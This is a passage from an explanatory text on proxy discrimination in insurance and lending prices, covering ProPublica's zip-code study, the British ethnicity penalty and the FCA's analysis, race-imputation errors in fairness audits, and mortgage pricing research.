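Removing a proxy can also widen the difference between groups, because some proxies narrow it. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, found this pattern in a European insurer's data on about 172,600 policyholders, with gender as the protected attribute. Women claimed 7.7% more often than men who were otherwise alike. One category of one rating factor marked customers who claimed much less often and were also more likely to be women. A model fitted without gender gives these customers a discount for their low risk, but a slightly smaller one because they are more likely to be women. This brings women's average price closer to men's.

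The PD measure can miss this kind of proxying. In the small example, suppose the probability that a customer is in the protected group is 0.875 − 0.75X, so it falls as X rises. The unawareness price becomes 1.375 + 0.25X, which rises more slowly than either full-information price. Because the formula allows weights that add up to less than 1, the flatter price is acceptable under the formula and PD is zero, even though X is still a proxy for D. Replacing the unawareness price with the discrimination-free price, 1 + X, would widen the gap between the groups' averages from 0.06 to 0.25.

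These objections don't apply to deleting a single variable that reveals ethnicity and adds little else. Covariate 17 might be one, but nobody outside the study can judge, because Lindholm and colleagues disguised every variable except age for commercial reasons. The case for keeping it is strong if level 3 describes a type of car that is expensive to insure, but weaker if it describes a payment method. Even if it is a payment method, the insurer would need to refit the model without it and measure the score again, since overlapping variables could supply the same information.

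### Reading a score of 0.00277

The square root of the PD is about 0.05, which means that the typical gap between a driver's unawareness price and the closest price free of proxying is about 5% of the typical spread in prices. In the health portfolio, the same formula gives the unawareness price a PD of about 0.25, so the typical gap is about half the spread.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) also interpreted PD in the preprint of *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* by changing the predicted cost of group 1 and recalculating the score, with the rest of the model unchanged. Adding 0.02 claims a year, or 5.5% of the group's claim rate, almost doubled PD from 0.00277 to 0.00531. Subtracting 0.04 claims, or 11%, lowered it to 0.00102, roughly the lowest such a change could produce. They regard changes of this size as substantial for a real insurer and conclude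 that the original score is practically significant.

Their test shows that the score responds strongly to the cost of group 1. Whether 0.00277 is a lot still depends on how much overcharging is tolerable, and the individual gaps of up to 0.06 claims a year are more useful for judging that. The low point in the test also suggests that group 1 makes roughly 0.04 more claims a year than drivers with the same permitted characteristics, because proxying is weakest when group 1 costs about the same as similar drivers in other groups. The raw difference is 0.12, so permitted characteristics probably explain about two thirds of it.

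A regulator might find an amount of money easier to use than a ratio. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025), a working paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes a method that measures unfairness in dollars for each policyholder and identifies the parts of a portfolio where it is greatest. This method also works only if the insurer has the protected attribute for the assessment.

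### One insurer, around the year 2000

The insurer's excesses, the part of each claim that customers pay themselves, are also confidential. Drivers with a low excess have more reason to claim for minor damage, so if drivers in group 1 tended to choose low excesses, that could explain some of their higher claim rate. The data also records the number of claims but not their cost. If group 1 made more claims but smaller ones, the groups would differ less in expected cost than in claim rate, and a price based on expected cost would leave less of a difference for other variables to proxy.

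The calculations also assume that the network's predictions for each group are correct. In their earlier paper on the multi-task network, Lindholm and colleagues warn that a model can be less accurate for groups with little data, and this may cause a form of discrimination their method doesn't address. Group 2, with 965 claims, is the most exposed to that error here.

Ethnicity in this portfolio had a larger proxy effect than gender did in the two portfolios that Abootalebi and colleagues studied. In the European data, changing one rating factor typically moved the price by 9.6% of the average premium through the factor's own link to claims, and by 0.24% through what it revealed about gender. In their other portfolio, of 100,000 motor policies, unawareness prices were very close to discrimination-free prices. They warn against generalising from either result, because the strength of a proxy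 depends on the type of insurance and the customers.

An insurer today can buy far more data about each driver than this one had, which should make ethnicity easier to infer. The preprint also tested the effect of making the model's guesses about who belonged to group 1 more accurate. The score rose by less and less as the guesses improved, and it was more sensitive to the cost of group 1 than to the accuracy of the guesses. On this evidence, better data would probably increase proxy discrimination in a portfolio like this one, but the increase would depend mainly on how much the groups' costs still differed after accounting for the new data.

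## Location in car insurance: Illinois and Britain

Lindholm and colleagues disguised almost every variable in their motor insurance data, so outsiders can't tell whether drivers' addresses acted as a proxy for ethnicity in the prices. Address is a likely proxy because ethnic groups live apart in many places. Researchers have studied how address affects car insurance premiums in Illinois and Britain. They had few or no records of customers' race and mostly compared areas instead of people.

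### Why insurers price by area

Most American car insurers base part of the premium on territory, the area where the customer keeps the car. Heavy traffic causes collisions, and thieves take more cars in some districts than in others. Most drivers go years without a claim, so an insurer can learn little about these risks from one customer's record and instead pools the claims of everyone nearby.

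Where housing is segregated, territory is also a proxy for race. *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* (2017), an investigation that the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published with Consumer Reports, describes how housing in Chicago became segregated. On a 1940 map for mortgage lenders, a federal housing agency coloured the district of East Garfield Park red for "hazardous" and described it as "threatened with negro encroachment". Investment dried up, white residents left during the 1950s and 1960s, and the district became mainly non-white.

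Insurers have sometimes deliberately used area in place of race. Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1940 that Travelers had refused him car insurance because he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem. In the 1960s, the life insurer MetLife in effect adopted fairness through unawareness when it stopped asking applicants their race, but it kept discriminating by dividing cities into areas and applying stricter criteria in those where minorities lived. In 2002 it agreed to pay up to $160 million in compensation for selling minorities substandard policies.

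Address can also act as a proxy for race unintentionally, even when each area's premiums match its claims. Testing for this properly requires each customer's race. A different complaint is that an insurer charges a minority area more than its residents cost to insure. Researchers can test for that with area averages alone, as most of the Illinois and British studies do.

### ProPublica's comparison of zip codes

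The Consumer Federation of America reported in 2015 that drivers in mainly African American neighbourhoods paid 70% more for car insurance, on average, than drivers in other areas. Insurers replied that drivers in those neighbourhoods had more accidents. To check this, ProPublica asked every state for claims data by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied it.

*How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares the price of insurance for one imaginary driver across zip codes. She is a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. A data company supplied insurers' quotes for her liability cover, which pays for injuries and damage to others. For each zip code, ProPublica also calculated the average loss, which is the total insurers paid out in liability claims divided by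 the number of cars they insured.

ProPublica then fitted one curve of premium against average loss for minority zip codes and another for the rest. Minority zip codes were those where more than half of residents were non-white in Illinois and Missouri, and more than two thirds in Texas and California, where the definition also included poverty and uninsured driving. Each insurer's gap was the ratio of the two curves' average predictions, using only zip codes with high losses.

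| Place | Years of claims data | Insurers | Insurers with a gap above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 2012–2014 | 34 | 33 |
| Chicago alone | 2012–2014 | 34 | 8 |
| Missouri | 2011–2015 | 25 | 21 |
| Texas | 2011–2015 | 18 | 9 |
| California | 2007–2011 | 21 | 8 |

The gaps in Illinois ranged from 9% to 110% and were about the same in safe and risky zip codes. In the other three states, gaps appeared only where losses were high.

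Between 2012 and 2014, insurers paid out about $172 a year per car in the Chicago zip code that includes East Garfield Park and $216 in the mostly white one that includes Lake View. But Geico quoted the teacher $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View. The difference came from property damage cover, because a 1972 Illinois law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago. Lawmakers passed it after black insurance brokers protested against a "color tax" on their neighbourhoods.

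That law probably explains much of the difference between the Illinois and Chicago rows. According to ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums*, many insurers charged a single price across the city, which was higher than their price in suburbs with similar losses. About a third of the state's minority neighbourhoods are in Chicago, so a high citywide price still raises the average for minority neighbourhoods.

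### One driver and everybody's losses

ProPublica compared the premium for one teacher with the average loss for all drivers in a zip code. James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, called this a basic error in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). In his example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost insurers $200 and people who drive 5,000 cost $100. Everyone in one zip code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority zip code drives 5,000. An insurer that charges a 10,000-mile driver $200 in both places is pricing correctly. Under ProPublica's method, though, that driver pays 1.0 times the average loss in the first zip code and 2.0 times in the minority one, which looks like discrimination.

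The teacher's expected cost is the area's risk multiplied by her own, and the average loss is the area's risk multiplied by the average resident's. Dividing the first by the second cancels the area's risk, so the ratio is high wherever the average resident's own risk is low. This could explain ProPublica's gaps only if drivers in minority areas were lower-risk than drivers in white areas for reasons other than where they live. Lower mileage could make them lower-risk, but credit scores should have the opposite effect, since the FTC found much lower scores among African Americans.

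Lynch also pointed out that customers buy different amounts of cover. If drivers in minority areas buy less, insurers pay less on large claims there, so the area's claims understate the cost of insuring the teacher, who buys $100,000 of injury cover per person. Only California adjusted its data for this.

ProPublica and Consumer Reports defended their work in a statement published in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism* (2017). They had repeated the analysis with more than 40 other driver profiles and found consistent results. That doesn't answer the mileage example, because each profile still compares one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers. They had better evidence on a separate objection, also raised by the California regulator, that one insurer's losses can differ from the average of all insurers. A 2015 filing by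 Nationwide disclosed its own losses by zip code in California. With those figures, the gap at its subsidiary Allied was 21%, compared with 14% using the state's figures. However, the two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.43, so the state's averages are a rough guide to any one insurer's losses.

Insurers later offered figures that do not rely on a single driver. *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021), a set of slides for state legislators, gives percentages from an insurers' association that appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims.

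| Place | Minority areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Rest of Illinois | 57.2% | 58.5% |
| Missouri | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Texas | 70.2% | 66.0% |

On these figures, drivers in minority areas outside Chicago paid about 2% more per dollar of claims than other drivers, and in the other three places they paid less. The slides don't explain how the association did the calculation, and it had an interest in the answer. Even if the figures are right, they are compatible with ProPublica's, because if careful drivers in minority areas pay too much and risky drivers there pay too little, the loss ratios can match those elsewhere while the teacher is overcharged.

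### Two tests on 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker reanalysed ProPublica's Illinois data in 2026 to illustrate how to audit prices. The data contain one quote for the same teacher from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 zip codes. In the 104 zip codes that are at least half non-white, the average quote was $482, which is 35.5% higher than the $356 average elsewhere. Recorded risk, measured by the state's figures for average loss per car, was only 11.6% higher in those 104 zip codes. If premiums had risen in proportion to recorded risk, the average quote there would have been about $397.

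Their test for conditional demographic parity fits one regression per insurer:

log(premium) = a + b · minority + c · log(recorded risk) + d · Chicago.

"Minority" is 1 for the 104 minority zip codes and 0 for the others, and "Chicago" is 1 for zip codes in the city and 0 for those outside it. The coefficient b measures how much more the insurer charges in minority zip codes than in other zip codes with the same recorded risk on the same side of the city boundary. It was positive for all 34 insurers, with extra charges of 9% to 43%, or $34 to $158 a year on the overall average premium of $370. The average extra charge across insurers was $84.

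An ordinary significance test checks whether b differs from zero. With a large enough sample, nearly every insurer would fail, however small the gap, while an unfair insurer might pass if the sample were small. Huang and Hooker instead require evidence that the gap is small. An insurer passes only if the 90% confidence interval for b lies wholly between 20% cheaper and 25% more expensive, and the gap is also below $18.51, or 5% of the average premium. They took these limits from a draft Colorado insurance rule and American employment law.

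No insurer passed, but 17 of the 34 failed only on the dollar limit. Their gaps were $34 to $74, and their confidence intervals were entirely inside the percentage band. Whether these 17 pass therefore depends on which tolerance a regulator chooses.

The second test applies the coefficient comparison for proxy discrimination to recorded risk. Huang and Hooker estimate c with and without the minority flag in the regression.

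### Standard errors for prices without randomness

To judge whether b or a shift in c could have arisen by chance, an auditor needs a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The usual formula treats the part of each price that the regression can't explain as random noise of the same typical size everywhere. But quotes aren't random, since identical details submitted to the same insurer at the same moment always get the same price. Chance enters only through which zip codes are in the sample. The unexplained part comes from features of the insurer's pricing that the regression leaves out, such as a surcharge for one territory, and it can be larger in minority zip codes than in white ones.

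Huang and Hooker replace the usual formula for standard errors with one that uses the size of the unexplained part in each zip code. The corrected standard errors for b ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so an auditor can't fix the problem by making every standard error larger. The correction did not change any verdict on conditional demographic parity, because the gaps were so large.

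It changed every result in the proxy test. The variance of a difference between two estimates is

Var(c − c′) = Var(c) + Var(c′) − 2 Cov(c, c′),

where c′ is the coefficient with the flag included. According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice drops the last term, as if the two regressions used separate data. Both use the same quotes, so a different sample of zip codes would move both coefficients in the same direction and leave the difference between them almost unchanged. Including the last term cut the standard errors by 92% on average. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, for example, c shifted by 12.5%. That was 1.3 standard errors under the old formula, too few to count as significant, and 15.7 under the new one.

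An auditor using the old formula would flag none of the 34 insurers, but with the new formula all 34 shifts are statistically significant, and 16 also exceed the 10% threshold.

The omitted-variable formula shows why all 34 were significant. The shift in c equals the insurer's minority gap, b, multiplied by the rate at which the minority flag rises with recorded risk. This rate is about 0.09 in the published results, and it is the same for every insurer because they all quoted for the same zip codes. An insurer with a gap therefore also has a shift, so the proxy test adds little to the parity test.

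The 10% threshold adds some information, but it doesn't measure race, because it depends on how closely an insurer's prices follow recorded risk. The same shift is a larger percentage of a smaller coefficient. USAA Casualty, with a gap of $35, exceeds the threshold at 11.5%. State Farm Mutual, with a gap of $92, doesn't, because its shift is 7.4% of a coefficient about four times as large. The recorded risk figure also comes from the state, and insurers' models may not use it. An auditor would have to run the test on an insurer's own territories or credit tiers to find out whether they act as proxies.

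### What else could leave a gap

Huang and Hooker present their results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any insurer. They study areas rather than people, use one driver profile and only two controls, and compare 2017 premiums with losses from 2012 to 2014. A systematic difference between minority and white areas could produce the $84 gap, but random errors in the old loss data couldn't easily do so, because they should largely average out over 104 zip codes.

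Rural driving is one possible explanation for the gap. Most insurers charged similar prices in minority and white parts of Chicago with similar losses, so the gap must come largely from the rest of the state. Many of the white zip codes there are rural, and people in them probably drive further. Their mileage raises the recorded risk above what the teacher would cost to insure there, as in Lynch's example. A city suburb with the same recorded risk would then have more dangerous roads, and insurers would have reason to charge her more. A control for urban and rural areas would test this, but the regression's only location control is the Chicago flag.

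Proxying could also produce the gap. An insurer has too few customers in most zip codes to measure each zip code's risk, so it may group zip codes or estimate their risk from other features. Drivers in a minority zip code with low losses would then pay the higher premiums charged in the riskier places it resembles. East Garfield Park may be an example. Insurers could settle the question by releasing their own losses by zip code, which they have long treated as trade secrets.

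### The British "ethnicity penalty"

The charity Citizens Advice started a similar dispute in Britain in March 2022. According to *Discriminatory Pricing* by Hann, Lynn and colleagues, it looked at the car insurance costs of more than 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt. People of colour reported paying £250 a year more than white people, and the difference remained after controlling for characteristics such as age, gender and income. In its own *Discriminatory pricing*, Citizens Advice called this difference the "ethnicity penalty".

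Citizens Advice also carried out 649 mystery shops across eight postcodes, using six invented customers with the same car, job and claims history, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where most people belonged to ethnic minorities. Changing the customer's name made no significant difference, so the higher quotes were due to the address, and white residents of those postcodes would pay them too.

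Citizens Advice said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference. But eight postcodes are very few for separating ethnicity from four other local characteristics. The debt figures cover many more people, but the regression did not include claims data, and people in debt may not be typical drivers.

Insurers denied using ethnicity. Direct Line said in Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* that two people with the same postcode and identical risks would pay the same whatever their names, though prices did differ between postcodes. The mystery shopping supports both statements. Direct Line was describing fairness through unawareness, which doesn't address the charity's complaint. Citizens Advice argued in its 2023 follow-up, *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year*, that such pricing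 could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act even if firms hold no data on ethnicity.

Other researchers also changed only the address. According to Motor Finance Online, BBC Verify found quotes about a third higher in the areas of England with the largest ethnic minority populations, even where accidents and crime were similar. The University of Bristol collected more than 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback. It found that local crime and collisions affected the price, and that drivers in more deprived areas paid a further 15% to 20%, according to Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025). The Bristol study measured deprivation, not ethnicity, but the two often overlap.

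### The regulator's £28

Citizens Advice had asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, to investigate. By 2024 the charity's estimate of the penalty, based on 20,495 debt clients, had risen to £307. The FCA published its own analysis, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in December 2025.

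The British study used insurers' own figures, which ProPublica did not have. The data covers 6.1 million policies from firms with more than half the market, and includes each policy's premium, claims paid and expected claims cost, which is the insurer's own prediction. The researchers matched each policy to census data on ethnicity for a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then used a regression to compare premiums between neighbourhoods, controlling for expected claims cost, the customer's age, features of the policy, and whether the area was urban or rural.

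Premiums were much higher in areas with more ethnic minority residents, and so were expected claims. In Luton, where 43% of people belong to ethnic minorities, premiums were almost £300 higher before any adjustment. After adjustment, a £28 difference remained on an average premium of £627, and Luton had one of the largest remaining differences in the country. Graeme Reynolds, an FCA director, wrote in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the regulator doesn't know, and probably can't know, why any difference remains. He suggested motoring convictions, fixed costs and uncertainty about risk as possible reasons.

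This is strong evidence against large overcharging, and far better than anything available for Illinois, but it is much weaker evidence on proxying. If an insurer's cost model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, the proxy's effect is already part of the expected claims cost, so adjusting for that cost removes it from the comparison. Barakov and colleagues also found that actual claims were generally higher in areas with more minority residents, but, as with smoking in the health portfolio, a real difference in claims doesn't rule out proxying. Separating the two effects in Luton would require data on individual drivers' ethnicity, which British insurers say they don't collect.

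The government's motor insurance taskforce drew on the FCA's findings in its December report. According to Financial Institutions News, one of its recommendations was that the FCA could consider limiting the risk factors insurers use or making them publish their pricing models. Reynolds expects lower premiums in these areas to come mainly from lower claims costs.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

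Instead of relying on the make-up of an area, auditors can guess each customer's race, which regulators in Colorado and New York contemplate. The usual method starts with how common each race is among people with a given surname, then adjusts for the first name and the place:

P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(first name | race) · P(place | race).

The auditor then gives each person the most probable race and enters it in a regression as if it were known.

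In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang measured the resulting errors using data on 1.85 million voters from 100 zip codes in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium of a standard driver of the same age, gender and zip code.

The method guessed race correctly for 81% of all voters but only 65% of Black voters. It labelled 32% of Black voters white. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black.

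Such errors shrink the measured gap by mixing the groups. Black voters' premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If everyone had paid the average for their actual group, people labelled Black would have paid $2.08 more on average than actual white voters, because 22% of them were white. People labelled white would have paid $0.37 more, because 11% of them were Black. The measured gap would have been $1.71, about a third smaller than the actual gap.

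With the actual premiums, the gap between voters labeled Black and those labeled white was $3.42, which is too large. The method uses place to guess race, so it tends to label a Black voter in a mostly white zip code as white and a white voter in a mostly Black zip code as Black. The people it labels Black therefore live disproportionately in mostly Black zip codes, where premiums are higher for everyone. After controlling for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 with voters' stated race and $2.27 with the guesses, so the method still overstated it. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the two figures were nearly the same.

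An auditor who sees only guesses about people's demographics can't tell which error is larger. The problem is worst when the price depends on location, because the guess and the price then depend on the same address. Xin and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat such audits as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. As an alternative, they point to a proposal in British government work that trusted third parties hold people's real demographic data and run the tests without showing the data to insurers.

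## Mortgage and loan prices set without race

One federal law requires American mortgage lenders to report applicants' race to the government, and another, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars them from using it to set the rate. Because race is reported, researchers can compare what borrowers of different races pay, which the motor insurance data from Illinois and Britain hardly allowed. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model* that American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for nearly 50 years and have used algorithms for most of that time.

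Lenders also cite fairness through unawareness in their defence. In 2019, a man complained that his Apple Card credit line was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022), a law review article, uses this reply as an example of the fallacy in its title, judging a pricing model by its inputs.

### From predicted default to an interest rate

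A lender that prices by risk first predicts the probability that a borrower will default, using the records of past loans. It then sets a rate at which the borrowers who repay cover the losses on those who don't. For a one-year loan of $1, the break-even rate r satisfies

(1 − p)(1 + r) + p · R = 1 + f,

where p is the probability of default, R is the amount the lender recovers after a default, and f is what the lender pays for its own funds. If f is 5% and R is 60 cents, a borrower with a 2% chance of default pays 5.9% and one with a 4% chance pays 6.9%. A lender that leaves race out of the prediction charges an unawareness price.

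Mortgage lenders have often set a "par rate" for a loan and let their brokers or employees charge more. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess describe lawsuits from around 2008 in which borrowers argued that black and Hispanic customers paid higher rates and fees even after accounting for the par rate. The courts couldn't see why a particular broker had charged a particular customer more, so the cases focused on the lender's policy of giving brokers discretion.

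### Mortgages that carry no default risk for the lender

A gap in interest rates between racial groups can come from either part of the price, and default risk justifies only the first. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) separate the two in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* by studying loans on which the lender does not bear the default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them against default. They charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, insures other mortgages, often for people with small deposits.

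Covering credit risk costs the lender the same for any two borrowers in the same fee category, so default risk can't explain why one pays a higher rate. Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers of equivalent risk on both kinds of loan, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimate that this costs minority borrowers over $450 million a year.

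The totals were larger in earlier versions of the study. In a 2019 version, Bartlett and colleagues put the gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on refinancing, at a total cost of $765 million a year. On a $200,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points is $158 a year. That is a small part of a borrower's payments, but in a 2018 draft they calculated that a gap of about this size was worth 14% of the average profit margin on a loan.

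The estimate depends on the guarantee removing all of the lender's risk and on borrowers paying similar amounts upfront. Borrowers can often pay an upfront fee, known as points, for a lower rate, so if minority borrowers bought fewer points, the gap in rates would overstate the gap in price.

Bartlett and colleagues also compared traditional lenders with "FinTech" lenders, which take applications online and process them with algorithms. The racial gap in rates was about the same at both for mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. For FHA loans, the gap was smaller at FinTech lenders among loans made between 2009 and 2015 and among refinancings in 2018 and 2019. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in approvals at FinTech lenders.

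The gap persists at lenders that never meet their customers, so in-person treatment by loan officers does not seem to be its only cause. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms may charge more where competition is weak, or to people who seem unlikely to shop around. Prices would then reflect willingness to pay as well as risk. An algorithm that learns which neighbourhoods accept higher quotes can charge minority borrowers more without any data on race.

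### A better default model and the borrowers who lose from it

Algorithms can also change the risk-based part of the price. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on American mortgages to compare two ways of predicting default. The traditional way is a logit model, in which each input raises or lowers the odds of default by a fixed proportion. The other is machine learning, which can find thresholds and combinations, such as a low credit score that matters far more when the loan is large.

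A more accurate model raises some borrowers' predicted risk and lowers others'. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to see their predicted risk fall. This could happen because a more flexible model describes more exactly how the permitted inputs relate to default, or because it uses those inputs as proxies for race, which they call triangulation.

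An invented example shows how a model's flexibility alone can widen a gap between groups. In two groups of 300 borrowers, default depends only on which of three credit scores a borrower has. The simple model has to fit a straight line through those scores.

| Credit score | Actual default rate | Simple model | Flexible model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 9.3% | 10% | 50 | 150 |
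| Middle | 4% | 5.3% | 4% | 150 | 50 |
| High | 2% | 1.3% | 2% | 100 | 100 |

The flexible model predicts every borrower's risk correctly. Only borrowers with middling scores benefit from it, and they make up half of group A but a sixth of group B. The gap between the groups' average predicted risk grows from 1.3 percentage points to 2. Adding the borrower's group would not improve the flexible model's predictions, so nothing in it acts as a proxy for group.

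Fuster and colleagues measured the two mechanisms by moving from the simple model to machine learning in steps. They added race to the simple model to see how much it could contribute, and changed the type of model to see the effect of flexibility. They attribute the wider disparities mainly to flexibility, because adding race changed the predictions of default only slightly, so a model had little to gain by inferring it. They note in a VoxEU column that the order of the steps affects the figures but not the overall finding.

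They also estimated how lenders would use the new predictions. Machine learning increases the disparity in interest rates among people who get a mortgage, but it benefits disadvantaged groups when lenders decide whom to approve. A lender that can better tell risky applicants from safe ones can lend to some people it would previously have turned away, at a higher rate than others pay. An auditor who looked only at the rates on completed loans would count those new borrowers as evidence of a wider gap.

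### A simulated lender in Boston

Fuster and colleagues measured how much race adds to a prediction, while Gillis asks how much a lender's other inputs reveal about protected attributes. Gillis uses unusually detailed mortgage applications from 1990, collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with more than 40 variables for each applicant. The data records who was refused a loan but not who defaulted, so Gillis fitted a model of refusals and scaled its results to match published default rates. Gillis then trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict these simulated defaults from the data of 2,000 applicants, with race excluded, and used it to price loans for another 2,000.

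The algorithm predicted higher risk for minority applicants than for white ones. To show how it could have had access to protected attributes, Gillis predicted them from the remaining variables. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the area's median age and 0.9 for marital status, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects, along with age. The variables were mostly traditional inputs, so a lender with data on shopping or phone use could probably predict these attributes more accurately.

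Gillis also compared the loan variables with zip codes, which are often suspected of being a proxy for race. The loan variables predicted whether an applicant was Black more accurately at nearly every cut-off. The two AUCs were 0.86 and 0.79, although the article's text assigns the higher one to zip codes, apparently by mistake. A lender that dropped only zip codes from its model would have removed the weaker predictor of race and kept the stronger one.

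Gillis and Spiess ran the Boston exercise three times, with race as an input, without race, and without race or the ten variables most closely correlated with it. Most of the gap in predicted risk remained when they removed only race. Removing the ten correlated variables as well narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. Part of that narrowing came from having fewer inputs, which makes a model less able to distinguish between borrowers and so brings its predictions closer together.

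These results show that unawareness can leave a large gap in prices, but they provide little evidence about proxying. Gillis and Spiess simulated data in which race has no effect on default among otherwise similar applicants. The full-information price and the unawareness price are therefore the same, so removing race was bound to change little. The gap in their simulation comes from differences in income, debt and credit history. Similarly, an AUC of 0.84 shows that a model could use age without being given it, but not that it did.

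Simulating defaults from refusals can also carry past discrimination into the simulated data. If Boston's lenders in 1990 refused some applicants because of their race, a model of refusals that ignores race would attribute part of that effect to variables correlated with race. The simulated defaults would then make those variables look like signs of risk. Gillis warns readers not to treat the figures as real-world results.

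### Age, wealth and the limits of deletion

Gillis distinguishes two reasons an algorithm might find a protected attribute useful. One is that the attribute stands in for something the lender can't see. For example, race may predict default because it is related to wealth. More data helps in this case, because a lender that can observe wealth directly has less use for race.

The other reason is that the attribute itself affects repayment. An older borrower is less likely to live long enough to repay a long loan, and this still matters after accounting for other variables. If a lender leaves out age and trains a model on customers' Amazon purchases, the model will tend to reconstruct age from what people buy. As the lender adds more data, the model's prices get closer to those of a model that includes age, until they are almost the same.

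Regulators could go further and approve a short list of inputs. When Gillis limited the simulated lender to a few traditional ones, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, its predictions became less accurate. Approving only inputs that cause default is difficult because nobody knows all the causes. An algorithm may find that owners of Android phones default more often, but buying a different phone wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay. The phone probably reflects income or something else that the lender can't observe.

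A short list could also shut out people who have never had a traditional loan. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had a record with too little information for a common scoring model to use. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than others to be in this position.

### Credit history and the cost of ignoring race

A credit score has a more obvious justification in lending than the insurance score the FTC studied, since people who have paid their debts on time will probably do so again. But it is more accurate for some borrowers than others. Traditional scores mostly count payments to large, established lenders and leave out rent, which minority households are more likely to pay. Gillis and Spiess add that minority borrowers may rely more on finance companies, whose credit rating agencies may treat less favourably. A 2007 Federal Reserve study,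 which Gillis cites, found that recent immigrants had lower scores than their repayment records justified.

*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) measures how accurately credit scores predict default for different groups of mortgage applicants. Because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, the study tracks whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used score predicted default 7% to 9% less accurately for minority and low-income applicants.

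An input that is less informative for one group can make a race-blind model unfair to that group. Gillis illustrates this with college attendance as a sign of earning ability, in a world where colleges discriminate against minority applicants. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 white and 100 minority borrowers, and half of each group have high earning ability. High-ability borrowers default 5% of the time and the others 15%, so both groups default at a rate of 10%. The lender can't see ability, only whether someone went to college. Among the white borrowers, 40 with high ability and 10 of the others went. Colleges admitted fewer minority students, so only 16 minority borrowers with high ability and 4 of the others went.

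Graduates default at 7% in both groups. Among people without a degree, white borrowers default at 13% and minority borrowers at 10.75%, because a larger share of the minority borrowers are able people whom colleges turned away. A lender that ignores race predicts 11.6% for everyone without a degree. Its average prediction is 9.3% for white borrowers and 10.7% for minority borrowers, though both groups default at the same rate. A lender that knows each borrower's race predicts 10% on average for both groups.

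Averaging race out, as Lindholm and colleagues do, would not help here. The predicted rate would be 7% for graduates and 11.9% for everyone else, and the gap between the racial groups would grow slightly, from 1.4 to 1.5 points. Their method removes what a permitted variable reveals about race, but the problem here is that having no degree means something different in each group. To correct for that, the lender would have to treat two people with the same answers differently because of their race. Gillis questions whether the law allows this.

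Adding information on individual borrowers avoids the legal problem. If rent payments or bank records identify the able people without degrees, the lender doesn't need to use race. Gillis reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, examined one lender's model that used non-traditional data. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and interest on approved loans was 16% lower on average. These overall figures don't show how much each racial group benefited.

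### Tracing unfairness to particular variables

A lender that finds a gap will want to know which inputs produce it. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022; published in *Management Science* in 2026) proposes a method that starts with a statistical test of whether a credit score treats two groups differently by more than chance would explain. The lender or regulator chooses which group standard the test uses.

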